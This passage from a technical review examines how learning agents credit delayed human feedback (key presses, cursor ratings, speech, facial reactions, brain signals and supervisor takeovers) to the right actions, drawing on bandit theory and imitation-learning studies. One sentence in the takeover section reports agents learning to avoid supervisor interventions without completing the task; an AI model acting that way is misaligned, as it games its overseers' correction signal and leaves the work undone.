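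The learner can also use how often the trainer comments. If she comments only on mistakes, every signal is −1, and the mixture above gives no reason to rate A higher than B. But three quarters of the signals arrive during A. Given that three quarters of signals are a step late, a learner that also estimates how often she comments on each action can explain this only if she comments on B and never on A. Her silence about A is then informative, provided she was watching.

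The assumption that each signal is meant for a single action is harder to relax. The posterior credits for one signal always sum to 1, so the model would divide praise for a five-second approach among the actions as though only one of them had earned it.

### How inference can entrench an early mistake

Posterior credit is only as good as the estimates behind it. Suppose the learner began with naive timestamp matching, which gave A an estimate of −0.5 and B an estimate of +0.5. The model now gives a positive signal a probability of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. When a positive signal arrives during B, the posterior credit for A is

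(0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.5.

The mistaken belief that the trainer dislikes A has canceled the correct evidence from the timing.

A learner that keeps the true delay distribution fixed recovers quickly from this start. Its estimate for A rises to −0.2 after one pass through the record and to +0.09 after two. But if it assigns each signal wholly to the most probable target, it may never recover. With slightly worse initial estimates of −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B, A's share of the credit for the same signal is 0.43, so the learner assigns the whole signal to B. It also assigns all the other positive signals to B and all the negative ones to A. The estimates become −1 for A and +1 for B, and further signals of the same kind reinforce them.

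Dividing the credit avoids this trap unless an estimate has already reached −1 or +1. The model then gives some signals zero probability for that action, so no number of them can change the estimate. A designer can prevent this by keeping the estimates slightly inside those limits.

Refitting the delay distribution can also introduce errors. In the calculation below, the learner starts from the naive estimates of −0.5 and +0.5 and updates them together with the delay distribution, using a record long enough that chance doesn't affect the result. The runs differ only in the learner's initial guess about the delay.

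| Initial guess: share of signals one step late | Final share | Final estimate for A | Final estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 86% | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The true values are 75%, +1 and −1. Starting with the correct share doesn't help, because the learner revises it to fit the mistaken preferences. A guess that is slightly too low leads the learner to infer that the trainer is usually prompt and likes the bad action.

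### When delay and approval can be told apart

The learner in the table can't detect its error because the wrong answer fits the averages as well as the right one. A trainer who likes A, dislikes B and responds late 75% of the time produces signals that average −0.5 during A and +0.5 during B. So does a trainer who dislikes A, likes B and responds late 25% of the time. The learner must estimate three unknowns (the trainer's opinion of A, the trainer's opinion of B and the share of late signals) from only two averages. In statistical terms, the unknowns are not *identifiable*, because different values predict the same observations. Collecting more signals from the same alternating behavior wouldn't help.

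Varying the sequence does. When the agent repeats A or B, the signals during the second one reveal the trainer's opinion of that action. The signals that arrive when B follows A then average +0.5, and if L is the share of late signals,

L × (+1) + (1 − L) × (−1) = +0.5,

which gives L = 0.75. Longer delays require longer runs. If the trainer likes both actions equally, her signals say nothing about the delay, but then it doesn't matter which action gets the credit.

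The steps of a real task often have a fixed order. Suppose a robot arm always reaches, grasps and lifts, taking one second for each. If praise for the grasp comes a second late, it looks the same as prompt praise for the lift. The learner could tell them apart only if the arm sometimes grasped without lifting, or paused between the two. This becomes harder to arrange as training succeeds, because a competent agent tends to do the same thing every time. The early part of a session, when the agent is still clumsy, may therefore give the most information about the trainer's delay.

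Calibration trials can also provide the missing information. The agent stands still, performs one unmistakable action and waits for the trainer's signal, so the learner knows which action the signal refers to and can measure the delay. A rough measurement may be enough to decide which action the trainer likes. In the alternating example, it would be enough to know that late signals outnumber prompt ones, and about 92% of ten-trial calibrations would show this. Because obvious actions are quick to judge, the measured delays may be too short, so the learner could start with them and adjust them gradually using the training data.

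### Adapting to an individual trainer

Methods that learn a trainer's delay distribution from her signals during training are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. Designers usually choose the delay by hand. Arumugam and colleagues describe it as a setting that depends on the trainer and the task, but their algorithm doesn't adjust it. The visual search test in *Design Principles* would have adapted the distribution to each person before training, but the researchers didn't try it.

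The closest recent method, by Zhu and colleagues, infers which actions led to a human takeover partly from the supervisor's own account of how much error she let pass. They assume that people can tell in hindsight roughly how late they were. The account adds some information that the signal's timing leaves out, but it also gives the supervisor more work.

Without experiments, it is hard to say how much a personal delay distribution would improve training. In *DQN-TAMER*, agents learned with a wrong distribution that covered the right steps, so the gain may be small when the designer's guess is reasonable. The gain should be larger for a trainer whose delays mostly fall outside the assumed window. An experiment could test this by having the same person train two agents, one using a fixed distribution and the other using a distribution fitted to that person's first few minutes of feedback.

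### Bandits with unlabeled rewards

Theorists have studied late rewards much more thoroughly in multi-armed bandits, which have K actions and no states. Some of this work assumes that each late reward is labeled with the round that earned it. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) makes this assumption, so its learner has to wait for rewards but doesn't have to infer which action earned them.

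Without labels, the long runs used by Pike-Burke and colleagues keep the extra regret to the order of K · E[τ], the same as with labels, if the player knows the mean delay E[τ] and an upper limit on the delay that isn't too large. This works because the errors at the two ends of a run partly cancel. About E[τ] rewards from the previous action arrive at the start, and about E[τ] rewards from the current action are still missing at the end, so the error in the run's total is about E[τ] times the difference between the two actions' average rewards. The error shrinks as the algorithm eliminates poor actions, because the remaining actions have more similar average rewards.

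The guarantee weakens when the player knows less. If it knows only the mean delay, the extra regret grows to K · E[τ] · log T over T rounds. If it also knows the variance V(τ), the extra regret is K · (E[τ] + V(τ)), which can be large when the distribution has a long tail. Pike-Burke and colleagues tested this on two actions that gave a reward 50% and 60% of the time. With exponentially distributed delays averaging 50 rounds, the version that used the variance took nearly 250,000 rounds to eliminate the worse action. At Mountain Car's speed, that would take more than ten hours. A trainer might need far less time, because her delays are usually much shorter than 50 steps and her preferences may be clearer, but the proof covers only the long run and doesn't guarantee that she would finish in one sitting.

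All of these bounds assume that each action's average reward stays the same. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021), which extends a 2018 conference paper, drops that assumption. Losses can change in any way from round to round, and each loss can arrive in pieces over as many as d later rounds. The player repeats each action for at least 2d + 1 rounds and uses only the losses observed in the last d + 1, which all come from that action. On the TurtleBot, a maximum delay of 0.8 seconds is about 24 steps, so each run would have to last at least 49 steps, or 1.6 seconds.

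In this harder setting, the missing labels increase regret. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order √((d + 1)KT), compared with √((d + K)T) when losses are labeled. With the TurtleBot's five actions and d = 24, the first is about twice the second. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on their rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

Later work changed what the player observes or has to know. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024) covers players who learn from comparisons between two actions, but still assumes a known limit on the delay. *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019) left the case of an imperfectly known delay for future research. Wang, Wang and Huang solved it in *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (2020) by making the runs steadily longer,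 for example by playing an action k² times in its kth run.

Longer runs help because the amount of reward that spills over the ends of a run is capped, however long the run is. If the mean delay is four steps, at most about 40 of the 385 rewards expected in an action's first ten runs would come from other actions. Over the first twenty runs, at most 80 of 2,870 would. When average rewards are fixed, the regret grows as log T, the same rate as for methods that must be given the delay in advance. When rewards can change, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. A player can therefore learn without knowing the delay distribution if it can keep repeating the same action.

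### Why the guarantees only partly apply to trainers

A trainer violates several of these assumptions. Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that every delay is drawn independently from one distribution, but a trainer's delays vary with the action and with her concentration. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for changing rewards can handle some of this variation, because it allows the timing to depend on what the player has done. But the total reward for each choice must be fixed in advance, which rules out trainers like those of the virtual dog, who based their ratings partly on its earlier behavior. None of these models allows a signal to come before its target action.

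A more basic difficulty is that an agent can't repeat a state-action pair at will, because its action may take it to a different state, as Mondal and Aggarwal (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*. Their algorithm, DUCRL2, instead keeps its policy fixed for long periods, so the agent takes the same action whenever it returns to a given state. Most of the reward it observes for that state during the period then comes from that action.

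This works only if the agent can tell which state each reward belongs to. In Mondal and Aggarwal's example, a website can record how much a customer has spent on computers but not which list of advertisements led to the purchases. A trainer's key press doesn't even identify the state. Without the state, rewards from all the state-action pairs visited in a period are mixed together, a case Mondal and Aggarwal leave unsolved.

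Even with the label, the guarantee is weak for short sessions. If S is the number of states and A the number of actions, delay adds a term of order d(SA)³ to the regret bound, where d reflects how much reward can arrive late. For a grid of 40 squares with four possible moves, (SA)³ is about 4.1 million. An agent can lose at most one unit of reward per step, so the bound is uninformative for the first several million steps. Overestimating d makes the bound larger, and underestimating it removes the guarantee.

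An agent that learns from a trainer could still benefit from keeping its policy fixed for a while. Feedback on the old policy would then have time to arrive before the new one takes effect, though the wait would also delay every correction.

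## How late are ratings, speech, facial reactions and brain signals?

Instead of pressing keys, a trainer can move a mouse along a rating scale, speak, or just watch while a camera records her face or electrodes record her brain activity. These channels differ in how soon she responds and in how long software takes to recognize her response. Engineers can measure the software's share of the delay and subtract it, but the trainer's share is harder to measure.

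### Continuous ratings

Researchers who build emotion recognition programs have studied rating lag closely because they train the programs on annotators' ratings. An annotator watches a recorded conversation and moves a cursor to show how calm or active the speaker seems (activation) and how negative or positive (valence). If the cursor trails the speaker by three seconds, the rating recorded when the speaker smiles describes what the speaker was doing three seconds earlier.

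Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, measured annotators' reaction lag by hand. They chose five moments of clear expression from SEMAINE, a collection of recorded conversations, and timed how long each of six annotators took to move the cursor in response. The average delay was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 seconds for valence, and most delays were between one and six seconds.

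These delays are several times longer than the reaction times for key presses. An annotator has to decide how far to move the cursor as well as when, and an expression may build up gradually. The lag also varied widely, though the sample was only five events. Valence ratings for one event lagged by between 1.4 and 9.9 seconds. One annotator's activation ratings lagged by 1.3 seconds at one event and 4.6 seconds at another.

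Timing every event by hand would take far too long, so Mariooryad and Busso (2013), in *Analysis and Compensation of the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, had already developed an automatic method. It uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum covers all combinations of x and y. It is zero if the variables are independent. The method has four steps:

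1. Software measures 20 facial movements and three head angles in each video frame, then sorts the frames into groups of similar expressions.
2. The researchers shift the ratings back by a trial delay, average them over annotators and over each sentence, and sort them into two to four classes.
3. They calculate the mutual information between the expression groups and the rating classes.
4. They repeat this for every delay from 0 to 10 seconds, in steps of 0.04 seconds.

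As the trial delay increased, the mutual information rose, leveled off and then slowly fell. Mariooryad and Busso took the start of the plateau as the lag, which favors shorter estimates. The average estimates ranged from 2.3 to 5.0 seconds, depending on what the annotators rated and the number of classes.

They tested the correction by training programs to recognize emotions from faces, using ratings shifted by one, two or three seconds or by the estimated lag. Accuracy was higher than with unshifted ratings in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the later paper, Mariooryad and Busso report an average relative improvement of more than 7% for programs that used faces and speech, so a program that was right half the time would be right about 54% of the time. The gain was modest even though the lag was longer than the typical sentence in the recordings, which lasted 2.76 seconds. Emotions often last longer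 than a sentence, so many late ratings would have been roughly right without the correction.

A learner could apply the same method to a recorded training session by finding the time shift at which the agent's behavior best predicts the ratings. The agent's behavior would still have to vary for the learner to tell one delay from another.

### One delay or many?

Shifting labels by a constant amount of time may be good enough for some purposes. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) notes that in Mariooryad and Busso's work, a constant shift usually performed as well as the mutual information method. In the 2022 study, annotators marked laughter in recordings. The researchers inserted six calibration clips in which they had timed the laughter precisely, measured each annotator's average delay on those clips, and shifted all of that person's labels by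 that amount.

The evidence for a variable lag comes from *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost, 2019). The researchers first tried constant shifts in a program that predicted emotion ratings from recorded speech. The best shift was 2.4 seconds for arousal, their term for activation. For valence, any shift from 2 to 3.2 seconds worked equally well.

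They then built a neural network that learned several delays at once and weighted each one according to the sound of the speech. It needed at least 8 delays to predict arousal and 16 to predict valence, while delays over 7.5 seconds contributed nothing. Laughter needed shorter delays than other speech, presumably because it is easy to interpret. When the researchers started the delays at negative values, training tended to make them positive, which supports interpreting them as human reaction times.

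However, the improvement was small. On one dataset, the network's agreement with the annotators (where 1 is perfect) was 0.02 higher for arousal and 0.056 higher for valence than that of an earlier network with no explicit delays. The earlier network processed long stretches of speech, so it could compensate for some of the lag.

### How GUIDE handles the lag

Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant delay is a reasonable assumption for GUIDE's continuous mouse ratings, so the learner doesn't have to spread credit over a window of time. They shifted the ratings back by two seconds in a bowling game and by one second in two maze tasks, finding treasure and chasing an opponent. They chose these delays by testing the system on themselves, then used them for all 50 participants.

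The constant delay is a convenient assumption, but the emotion studies give reason to doubt it. GUIDE recorded a rating about every half second, so a one-second shift moves each rating back by two samples. If a participant took two seconds to respond in a maze task, her ratings would still be two samples late after the correction. If she took half a second, they would be one sample early. A stationary pointer also keeps supplying its last rating, so a distracted trainer can go on approving of an agent that has started to fail, whereas with keys she would stop sending signals.

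Before training, each participant took a reflex test, clicking when the screen changed color. People with faster reflexes trained better agents in the chasing task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their ratings matched the agent's actions better. They may be right, but a one-second shift best fits a trainer who takes a second to respond, not the fastest one. People with faster reflexes may also have found the fast game easier to follow. The researchers could have tested their explanation by giving each person a different shift and checking whether faster reflexes still went with better agents.

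The choice of delay also complicates GUIDE's comparison with Deep TAMER. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 40 percentage points higher in the maze tasks than agents trained with an updated version of Deep TAMER. That version applied each click to actions taken 0.2 to 1 second earlier. If the typical delay really was one second, and clicks took as long as mouse ratings, roughly half the clicks would have come too late to credit the actions they were meant for. GUIDE also learned from the environment's rewards, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from matching feedback to actions more accurately.

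### Why comparing ratings doesn't remove the lag

*Pref-GUIDE* uses the ratings collected for GUIDE to train a reward model that can keep teaching the agent after the person leaves. It assumes that people's standards change. A trainer may praise an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to go straight to the treasure, so the same rating can mean different things at different times.

The method therefore compares ratings only within a window of ten samples, or five seconds. Each window contains 45 pairs. If the ratings in a pair differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as equal. Otherwise, the higher-rated behavior is preferred. The reward model r then learns to predict these preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula,

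P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Comparing two ratings cancels anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount, such as a generous mood. A lag changes which behavior a rating refers to, not its size. If every rating describes behavior from d steps earlier, then

rating(t₁) − rating(t₂) = H(t₁ − d) − H(t₂ − d),

where H(t) is the trainer's judgment of the behavior at time t. The difference is a correct comparison of the behavior at t₁ − d and t₂ − d, but the method attaches it to the behavior at t₁ and t₂.

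For example, suppose an agent that has been approaching the treasure for some time continues for the first five samples of a window, then moves away for the last five. The trainer's ratings are two samples late, so the first seven are high and the last three are low. Of the 25 pairs that compare approaching with moving away, 15 get the correct preference and 10 count as equal. The reward model also receives six false preferences, which favor the first two samples (one second) of moving away over the last three.

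Short windows make this worse because any window that contains both good and bad behavior also contains a change between them, which is where late ratings cause the most errors. Suppose good and bad runs last 30 samples each and the ratings are again two samples late. Comparing samples from anywhere in the session would give the correct preference for about 87% of good–bad pairs, but comparing them only within ten-sample windows would give it for about 51%.

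In practice, agents performed worse without the windows, so changing standards seem to have been the bigger problem in these tasks. If the stored ratings already include GUIDE's shift, only each person's remaining error matters. With feedback from the 15 trainers who scored highest on cognitive tests, *Pref-GUIDE* outperformed GUIDE in all three tasks. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure.

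A version that combined the votes of all 50 trainers' reward models performed best. Voting can reduce errors that differ between people, but it can't remove a lag that they share. If all the ratings are shifted by the same amount to correct for that lag, some people's ratings will be early and others' late, and those errors may partly cancel.

### Speech

Spoken feedback takes longer to deliver than a key press because words take time to say, so the delay can depend on the trainer's choice of words. As an invented example, suppose a trainer starts to say "no" 0.6 seconds after a mistake and takes 0.3 seconds to say it. If the speech recognizer waits for half a second of silence to make sure she has finished, the agent receives the feedback 1.4 seconds after the mistake. A longer objection, such as "no, don't go that way," might last 1.2 seconds and reach the agent after 2.3 seconds.

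The learner can avoid most of this problem by using the time when the trainer started speaking, which the audio recording preserves. Both objections then have the same delay of 0.6 seconds. The recognizer's result still arrives late, but the learner can apply it to the right part of the record. The delays that Khorram and colleagues estimated don't show how soon a trainer starts to speak, because their annotators heard speech and responded with a cursor.

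### Facial reactions

People can give feedback through facial reactions without meaning to, but software must work out what each reaction means and what caused it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the score, so they had a reason to care, but the researchers did not ask them to teach the taxi or react to it.

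Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some came early because people could see where the taxi was heading. Frowns were associated with bad events and nods with good ones, most often about 1.5 seconds after the event. Smiles were common but did not clearly indicate either kind of event, although several earlier studies, including the one that introduced DQN-TAMER, treated every smile as approval.

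Cui and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the type of event from the viewer's face and head movements. They tried different time windows within the range in which reactions tended to begin. The best window started at the event and covered the next 12 groups of video frames, which lasted at most about 3.6 seconds. People sometimes reacted before the event, but predictions were best without those earlier reactions. The network can't make a prediction until the window ends, but this wait is fixed, and each window is matched to a known event.

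The researchers measured accuracy by whether the program could rank the three types of event from best to worst. On recordings it had not trained on, it did significantly better than chance. When six of the paper's authors tried to infer the ranking from people's faces, with the objects disguised, only one did significantly better than chance.

In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi updated its beliefs about the objects as it drove. It scored better than a randomly acting taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up assigning the highest probability to beliefs that lead to the best behavior. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran this test informally with unpaid friends, who had less reason to care about the score.

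These results depend on knowing when something important has happened. The taxi hits an object at a definite moment, and several uneventful steps often pass before it hits another. When Cui and colleagues tried to predict from faces whether each individual action was the best available, the network did no better than guessing the average. They suspect this was because consecutive steps had nearly identical facial recordings but different correct answers. Cui and colleagues could therefore use facial reactions to identify a good or bad event, but not to tell which of the preceding turns deserved the credit.

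The window was also too short for a second task, in which a robot arm sorted cans and other objects. Each attempt lasted up to 20 seconds, so the researchers averaged the network's scores over the whole attempt. When they combined all the viewers' reactions to rank eight attempts, the ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaging avoids the need to find the moment that caused a reaction, but it gives the robot only one score for the whole attempt.

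### Brain signals

When people make a mistake or see one, their brains produce a characteristic signal called an *error-related potential*. It can be detected with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, the signal has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the triggering event and a positive peak 200 to 500 milliseconds after it. Its timing is more regular than a rating's because the person doesn't have to decide on a response or move.

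The signal is hard to see among the brain's other activity. The review shows its shape by averaging 185 trials from one person. An agent that learns during a task can't wait for 185 examples of the same mistake, so a classifier has to estimate from a single recording whether the person saw an error.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used this method to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The EEG recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. A neural network estimated the probability that each recording contained an error response, and the arm received a reward of one minus that probability. It also received rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions.

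In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when it learned from brain signals. It never succeeded with only the task rewards and penalties, and it succeeded 54% of the time with detailed rewards that the researchers designed by hand. Kim and colleagues call the brain-based and hand-designed results comparable, which is generous for a gap of 15 points, although results varied a lot between runs. The arm's learning is still notable because the classifier was usually only 70% to 90% accurate.

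The experiment provides little evidence about delay because nobody watched the simulated arm. The researchers replayed old recordings already cut into two-second segments, each aligned with the known start of an event. A live system using the same segments would also have to collect up to two seconds of data before classifying a response whose main peaks occur in the first half second.

A real robot's errors often have no clear start. Suppose the arm gradually moves too close to a bottle. One person may notice after 0.3 seconds and another only after 1.5 seconds, when a collision looks likely. The brain response follows soon after each person notices, so an EEG can show when they noticed but not how long the arm had already been moving the wrong way.

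The regular timing of the brain response therefore removes very little of the uncertainty. If the time to notice has a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds and the brain's response time has one of 0.05 seconds, and the two are independent, the total delay has a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.502 seconds.

Even a perfectly constant brain response would reduce this only to 0.5 seconds.

Without a known start, the classifier also has to check the recording continuously, so it has many more chances to be wrong. If it checks four times a second and labels 10% of normal segments as errors, it will raise about 24 false alarms a minute. An arm that makes six real mistakes a minute would then receive far more false alarms than correct detections. Requiring several detections in a row would reduce the false alarms but lengthen the delay.

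| Channel | When the person responds | When the learner can use it | How the learner aligns it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion ratings with a cursor | Mostly 1 to 6 s after the event | Immediately | Constant shift or several learned delays | Mariooryad and Busso; Khorram and colleagues |
| Agent ratings with a mouse | Assumed to be 1 or 2 s, depending on the task | Immediately | Constant shift | Zhang and colleagues |
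| Speech | 0.6 s to start speaking | 1.4 s for a short word | Start of the word | Invented example |
| Facial reactions | Often about 1.5 s after the event for frowns and nods | Up to about 3.6 s after the event | Window starting at a known event | Cui and colleagues |
| Error-related potentials | Peaks from 0.08 to 0.5 s after the triggering event | Up to 2 s after the event | Segment aligned with a known start | *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*; Kim and colleagues |

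## Which actions caused a late human takeover?

A supervisor who takes control of a robot gives it more information than a trainer who presses a key, because she also demonstrates what to do. But her feedback is still delayed, because she takes over after the robot has gone wrong. Her demonstration therefore begins in a state that a good policy would have avoided. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot can learn to avoid trees, but she hasn't shown it how to stay on the path.

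### Learning only from the recovery

Most research on takeovers belongs to *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns by copying an expert. The simplest form, behavior cloning, trains the policy on recordings of the expert doing the task. Experts seldom make mistakes, so the recordings contain few recoveries, and a small error can lead the agent into states it has no examples of. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the agent reach such states and has the expert provide the action she would take there. When the task is driving, people find this hard if the car ignores their steering or obeys it only some of the time.

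*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for "human-gated DAgger", lets the supervisor decide when to take control. The agent drives until she judges that it has entered an unsafe state. She then steers it back to safety and returns control. The method adds only her recovery actions to the training data, which already include some ordinary demonstrations, and retrains the policy on all the data.

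Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavior cloning on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behavior cloning policy had one collision and six departures. The researchers caution that they had too little data from the real car for firm conclusions, though HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

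They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the supervisor can't quickly recognize and respond to danger. Even where she can, she has to watch constantly, which *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) describes as potentially exhausting. Late takeovers can distort the safety threshold that HG-DAgger learns. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the method records how much they disagree whenever the supervisor takes over. It sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these records. If the disagreement grows as the car drifts, late takeovers will make the threshold too high.

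*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) identified a more basic problem, and a longer version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), illustrates it with a small example. An agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a state where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. An agent that always goes left and then copies the expert's recovery perfectly makes no errors on the data that HG-DAgger collects, so training does not teach it to go right. Although the expert in this example takes over at the very next state, the takeover still comes after the choice that made it necessary.

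The example leaves out the ordinary demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts with, which might show the agent going right. They help less when the agent drifts into situations they don't cover.

### Treating the steps before a takeover as bad

Spencer and colleagues' own method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also learns from what the agent did before the takeover. It assumes that the supervisor considers some state-action pairs good enough, leaves the agent alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The learner gives each pair a cost Q(s, a) and chooses the action with the lowest cost. The record of a takeover puts three kinds of constraint on Q, where B is a fixed boundary between good and bad:

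- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the agent's earlier steps, which the supervisor allowed.
- Q(s, a) > B for the agent's last few steps before the takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the supervisor's action a and every alternative a′, so that the agent copies her.

A designer can also mark the first part of the supervisor's recovery as bad, since she starts from a poor position. The agent still copies her actions there but learns to avoid the positions that require them.

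In simulation, EIL learned from fewer samples than HG-DAgger. The results were more mixed in a test with a human supervisor and a real one-tenth-scale car. To learn to take a sharp right turn reliably without collisions, the car needed 1,120 time steps of driving with EIL, 311 of them by the supervisor, and 560 with HG-DAgger, 223 of them by the supervisor. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to training data made up largely of abrupt recoveries. In this test, learning from the steps before the takeover made the car drive more smoothly but didn't help it learn to avoid collisions sooner.

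### How far back the blame should reach

EIL's designer has to choose how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. Suppose a car speeds up for five steps as it approaches a bend, then brakes for 20 steps. Braking is the right response but comes too late, and the supervisor takes over at the end of it.

| Steps marked bad before the takeover | Speeding-up steps marked bad | Speeding-up steps marked good | Other steps marked bad |
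|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 |
| 22 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The two shorter windows label the mistake as acceptable and the attempt to correct it as bad. Naive timestamp matching makes a similar error when a key press comes late. The 30-step window covers the whole mistake, but it also marks all the braking and five steps of ordinary driving as bad. If the supervisor had taken over after only five steps of braking, the same window would have marked 20 steps of ordinary driving as bad. No fixed window length works when some takeovers come later than others.

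Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, and they observed that it usually entered a bad state after planning to do so for about that long. The supervisor's reaction time was usually much shorter. Other researchers have since presented the bad labels as a way to handle slow reactions. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the labels as running from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the supervisor returns control. In their experiments, however, Spencer and colleagues marked none of the supervisor's steps as bad.

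Zhu and colleagues faced the trade-off when they tested EIL on late takeovers, using windows of 5 and 30 steps. EIL did poorly both when they labeled every step outside the 5-step window good and when they labeled all 30 steps bad. They concluded that the 30 steps contained both good and bad behavior. Their final version labeled a step good only if it was outside the 30-step window.

*RLIF* (2023) penalizes the agent for a takeover and uses reinforcement learning to estimate which earlier actions tend to lead to one, so it doesn't need a window. But an agent can avoid takeovers without doing its job. In a simulated landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the supervisor sometimes interrupted behavior that an expert would also show. Both algorithms tested there learned to avoid these interruptions, but only RIFT also completed the task.

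### Moving the correction back in time

Marking an action as bad doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, fill the gap by extending the supervisor's correction backward. They include her reaction time explicitly in their model, in which she takes over at step t if

p(s_{t−k*}, a_{t−k*}) > 1 − δ,

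where p is the probability of a catastrophe as she perceives it, 1 − δ is the highest probability she accepts, and k* is her unknown delay in steps. She is therefore responding to what the car did k* steps ago. In one sequence of seven snapshots from their driving simulator, the car is already out of its lane in the first, but the supervisor doesn't take over until the fourth.

The *backtracking* method keeps a record of the last M steps. When the supervisor takes over, the method replaces the agent's recent actions with values between the agent's action M steps ago and the supervisor's first action. Suppose the car was steering straight ahead (0) four steps before the takeover, and the supervisor steers left at −0.4. With linear interpolation, the three steps in between become −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so the car learns to start correcting earlier and more gently.

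This works only if the action M steps ago was still a good one. If M is too small, the record doesn't include the mistake, and if it is too large, the method changes actions that needed no correction. The new actions are also guesses. Replacing an emergency swerve with a gentler, earlier one is often sensible, but if the supervisor swerved left around a car that the agent should have followed at a distance, the agent should have slowed down instead.

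Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts where the car should be k steps from now, and the lower level chooses an action to get it there. During training, the goal is the state the car actually reached k steps later. If the supervisor has brought the car back to the right path by then, the goal is correct even though the car took a poor route to it.

A larger k leaves her more time to do this but makes it harder to learn which action to take now. The researchers tested values of k from 1 to 15 steps, at four steps per second, and 5 steps (1.25 seconds) worked best. Because that figure reflects both considerations, it isn't an estimate of reaction time. Cars trained with both methods drove farther and longer between takeovers than cars trained with either alone. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction of what the supervisor wanted is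 a heuristic.

### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), tries to find the costly steps within a long window instead of treating them all alike. It assumes that the supervisor has a private cost c*(s, a) for each state-action pair and adds up the costs of recent steps. She takes over at step t when

Σᵢ c*(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α, for i from t − w to t.

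Here w is the length of the window and α is her *intervention threshold*, the total error she tolerates. If each step of a drift adds 0.2 to the total, a supervisor with α = 1 takes over on the sixth step and one with α = 3 on the sixteenth. A single blunder that adds 5 makes both take over at once. If each step adds only 0.05 and w is 30, the total over the window never exceeds 1.55, so the supervisor with α = 3 never takes over, however far the car drifts.

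The "delay" in this model therefore represents tolerance for error, not reaction time. A person who tolerated no error but needed 0.6 seconds to respond would still take over late after a sudden swerve, whereas the model has her take over immediately. In the experiments with people, supervisors sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover and sometimes didn't react in time.

LfDI has no access to c*, so it learns its own cost function c(s, a) by comparing segments of driving. If one segment ended in a takeover at threshold αᵢ, its true cost exceeded αᵢ. If another had no takeover at threshold αⱼ, its true cost was at most αⱼ. The first segment therefore had the higher true cost whenever αᵢ ≥ αⱼ. A segment with a takeover at threshold 1 can't be ranked against one without a takeover at threshold 3, because the supervisor may have tolerated worse driving in the second.

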